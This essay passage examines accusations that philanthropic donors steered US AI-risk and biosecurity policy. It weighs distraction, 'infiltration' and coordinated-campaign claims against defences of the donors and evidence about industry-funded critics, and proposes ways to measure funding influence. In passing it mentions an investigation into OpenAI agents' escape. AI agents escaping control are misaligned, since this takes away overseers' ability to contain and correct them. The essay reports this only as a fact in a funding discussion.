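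That is good evidence about newspaper readers, but Raji and Venkatasubramanian were talking about Congress. People can worry about two things at once, but a committee has limited time for hearings, and a day used for pathogens can't be used for privacy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but don't settle what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

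The critics' weakest step is their assumption about what Congress would have done otherwise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into the questions of whether a supposed effect of the catastrophe debate exists, whether the debate caused it, and whether it draws attention from current harms. The paper also offers a simpler account of investment in AI than the claim that talk of extinction drove it: ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then raised the fears.

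Nobody has shown that senators would have regulated facial recognition if donors had not funded work on AI and biology. Congress regularly neglects subjects for reasons unrelated to philanthropy. President Biden's 2023 executive order included both biological measures and a section on civil rights, so officials did not have to choose between them in that case.

The imbalance in funding may have shrunk too. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes large new philanthropic commitments to AI in the public interest, including Humanity AI and Current AI. Their grants have gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism and community work. (The paper criticizes all of these donors for not requiring independent testing of the AI systems people use.) Researchers could test the objection properly by comparing committees that hosted funded fellows with similar committees that didn't, counting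 hearings and bills on privacy and bias before and after the fellows arrived.

### The "epic infiltration"

Another biosecurity researcher in Washington, who also requested anonymity for fear of a backlash from funders, gave Politico the most quoted description of the network, calling it "an epic infiltration." A researcher who worked on both AI and biosecurity said that constant repetition had pushed lawmakers to treat existential risk as likely or inevitable, and that Washington had "skipped entirely over" research into whether the risk existed.

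The most persuasive version of this account does not require a conspiracy or dishonest experts. An official can hear the same warning from a fellow in the office, a think tank and a witness at a hearing, and treat them as three independent sources even though they share funders. People who doubt the warning keep quiet because they may need money from the same donors next year. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, added that technologists who disagreed lacked the money or organizations to argue the opposing case.

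The word "infiltration" implies that the newcomers hid their purpose, but Open Philanthropy advertised its fellowship online and published the first fellows' names. The researchers also described no case of a funder punishing a critic. Fear can silence people even when no punishment is known, but it could also come from a mistaken belief about the funder. A reporter looking for sceptics found more than half a dozen, which doesn't show how common their view was.

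Researchers could settle much of this by anonymously surveying staff at funded organizations about how much they think AI raises biological risk, then comparing the answers with what those organizations publish. A large gap would be strong evidence that funding affects what people say. Coefficient Giving could also cheaply reduce the fear of losing funding by promising multi-year support to a few of its best-informed critics.

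### The coordinated campaign

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, went much further in 2025, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The donors had spent a great deal in the United States, but Sacks did not show that the gap opened when their spending rose. The two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. It would be better to compare the United States with other rich democracies where those donors spent little.

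Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses from AI, not the dangers that billionaires talk about. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support his claim. If donors' money had shaped public opinion, people would presumably worry most about the dangers the donors emphasize.

Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against online censorship, proposes a more careful mechanism in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It describes a cycle in which AI companies commission safety tests, nonprofits interpret alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidize journalists who report on them. The resulting fear increases demand for the same nonprofits to serve as official referees. The cycle would not need a leader, because each participant could be following its own interests.

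Parts of this cycle exist. The nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated the OpenAI agents' escape, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. The news site Transformer gets most of its money from the same funder.

The group is wrong about the purpose of the cycle. It argues that people who once policed speech on social media now want to control AI, and its main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 Ovadya suggested ways to restrict Donald Trump's Facebook posts, such as a seven-day delay, and he later advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules. His work connects content moderation to AI policy, but it has nothing to do with pathogens, and a law that makes DNA companies check their customers gives nobody control over political speech.

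Wang, writing in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, relied even more on personal connections. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Wang linked leaders of a nonprofit that helped organize the letter to effective altruism. One of them, Page Hedley, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But the Future Fund collapsed in 2022, and Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025. Hedley also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. That link is stronger, but it still isn't evidence that anyone directed the letter.

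Every open letter involves coordination, and this one publicly credited the nonprofits that helped. Proving a hidden campaign would require other evidence, such as messages in which a donor told several grantees what to publish and when. The administration has itself campaigned against the movement, with little sign of success. Forlini cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

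### The case for the donors

Defenders first argue that Open Philanthropy filled a gap. Samuel Hammond, an economist at FAI and an ally of effective altruists, credited them with starting to build a policy network on AI risk nearly ten years earlier, "when it wasn't on anyone's radar". Alexander Berger pointed out that people had called Open Philanthropy's pandemic work speculative until COVID-19 arrived. Somebody has to fund research on a danger before it causes harm, and governments had mostly declined to do so.

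This defence is stronger for 2017 than for 2026, because a donor can less easily cite neglect to justify dominating a field once other funders arrive. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, with $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute alone.

The grantees also disagree with one another. RAND's papers reach different conclusions, and Johns Hopkins considered present risks low when others were warning about them. Berger said that the funder had "no desire to paper over" real disagreement among experts. Transformer has even criticized the field that its main funder supports. Its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Such disagreement doesn't answer critics who object to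 the choice of subject.

Open Philanthropy also published most of its grants, and its critics found them through those disclosures. Donor-advised funds and discretionary gifts limit its openness, but large technology companies rarely explain their influence as fully. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, a year in which Open Philanthropy set aside about $3 million for its first fellows. Most of that lobbying had nothing to do with AI, but a commenter on *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a discussion of a later Politico article, had some reason to complain that the reporter treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious".

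The most basic defence is that a claim can be true no matter who paid for it. As Adelstein put it, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". That is right, but funding still matters when we have to rely on an expert's word.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious, and that an expert would warn about it 90% of the time if it were. If the expert would also warn 10% of the time when the danger was not serious, hearing the warning should raise the official's estimate to 69%. If a strong incentive to warn raises that 10% to 60%, the estimate should rise only to 27%. At worst, the expert is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is serious, and the official's estimate should stay at 20% rather than fall.

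The defence is therefore much stronger for experiments than for testimony. Anyone can check the method of a published trial, whoever funded it. Jeff Alstott of RAND cited no study when he told senators that AI could already assist biological attacks, so they had to trust his judgment, and possible sources of bias in it were relevant.

### The money behind the critics

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who funds the critics of AI safety groups. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, had resigned on September 8 with a warning about AI that spread very widely. Within days, many Twitter accounts were attacking AI safety groups as a "doomer cult", allies of the left or a front for large AI companies.

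Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, found dozens of accounts that promoted these arguments, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. All nine had appeared before the resignation, and each became much more common after it. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the AI industry supports. Johnston concluded that the accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

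According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the political group Leading the Future received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. These donors have an obvious financial interest in light regulation. But by November 6, groups on their side had spent $27.9 million on the 2026 elections, less than the $44.4 million spent by groups that favoured AI safety or populist restrictions on AI.

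Johnston's evidence of coordination has much the same weakness as Wang's. He chose accounts because they promoted the attacks, so we cannot tell from the sample how accounts without industry ties behaved. We would also expect a burst of posts after a famous resignation if hundreds of people were separately annoyed by it. Johnston did find commentators with no known industry links, including some on the left. He also conceded that the well-funded groups warning about AI deserve scepticism.

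Selection probably explains much of this money too. Investors who dislike regulation support people who already oppose it, just as donors who fear pandemics support people who already share that fear. This funding doesn't discredit Raji, Venkatasubramanian or the anonymous biologists, whose criticisms long predate the 2026 campaign and are often directed at AI companies too.

### What would count as evidence of influence

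Scholars have studied how money and social ties shape research without assuming that anyone gives orders. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) treats the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four things that hold this community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might find the subject through a forum, choose a career with the community's advice, and later write papers that other members cite.

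This describes how a view can spread and persist, and funding helps at every stage. It does not show that the view is wrong or that members would think differently without the money, since climate scientists and heart surgeons also form communities with shared methods. The particular danger is that members check one another's work too gently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses this worry about a "monoculture" by proposing that researchers publish their materials and document their tests so outsiders can challenge them.

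Research on military funding suggests a more direct method. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) followed several series of US Defense Department funding calls over time and examined how they defined the problems AI researchers should solve. It found that calls for "basic" research made it easier for scientists not to think of their work as serving lethal ends, although it still served a military agenda. General support may have a similar effect in policy research, because someone writing a paper on AI and pathogens that no donor commissioned can feel independent while still doing the work the donor hoped for.

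The study also found that agencies and researchers enlisted each other. Grantees can influence donors, and that probably happened here, because Open Philanthropy's staff learned about biosecurity from Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins before they funded his centre. A grant list doesn't show whether an expert persuaded the donor or the donor looked for an expert who agreed.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals would suit this method. Researchers could record which subjects biosecurity organizations that applied had studied before the call and which they took up afterwards, and compare the changes with those at organizations that did not apply. Subjects the funder dropped may be even more informative. If grantees stop writing about far-UVC light soon after the funding ends, while unfunded scientists continue, the change in funding is a more likely cause than a change in the evidence.

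The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is closer to a natural experiment. Its Future Fund had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety in about six months, and the money stopped because of a fraud unrelated to the grantees' opinions. Researchers could compare what those grantees published over the following two years with the work of similar organizations that kept their donors. Looking only at the grantees before and after the collapse would mix its effects with those of ChatGPT, which was released the same month and affected both groups. If the organizations that lost their funding became just as worried about AI and biology as the others, something other than money probably changed their minds.
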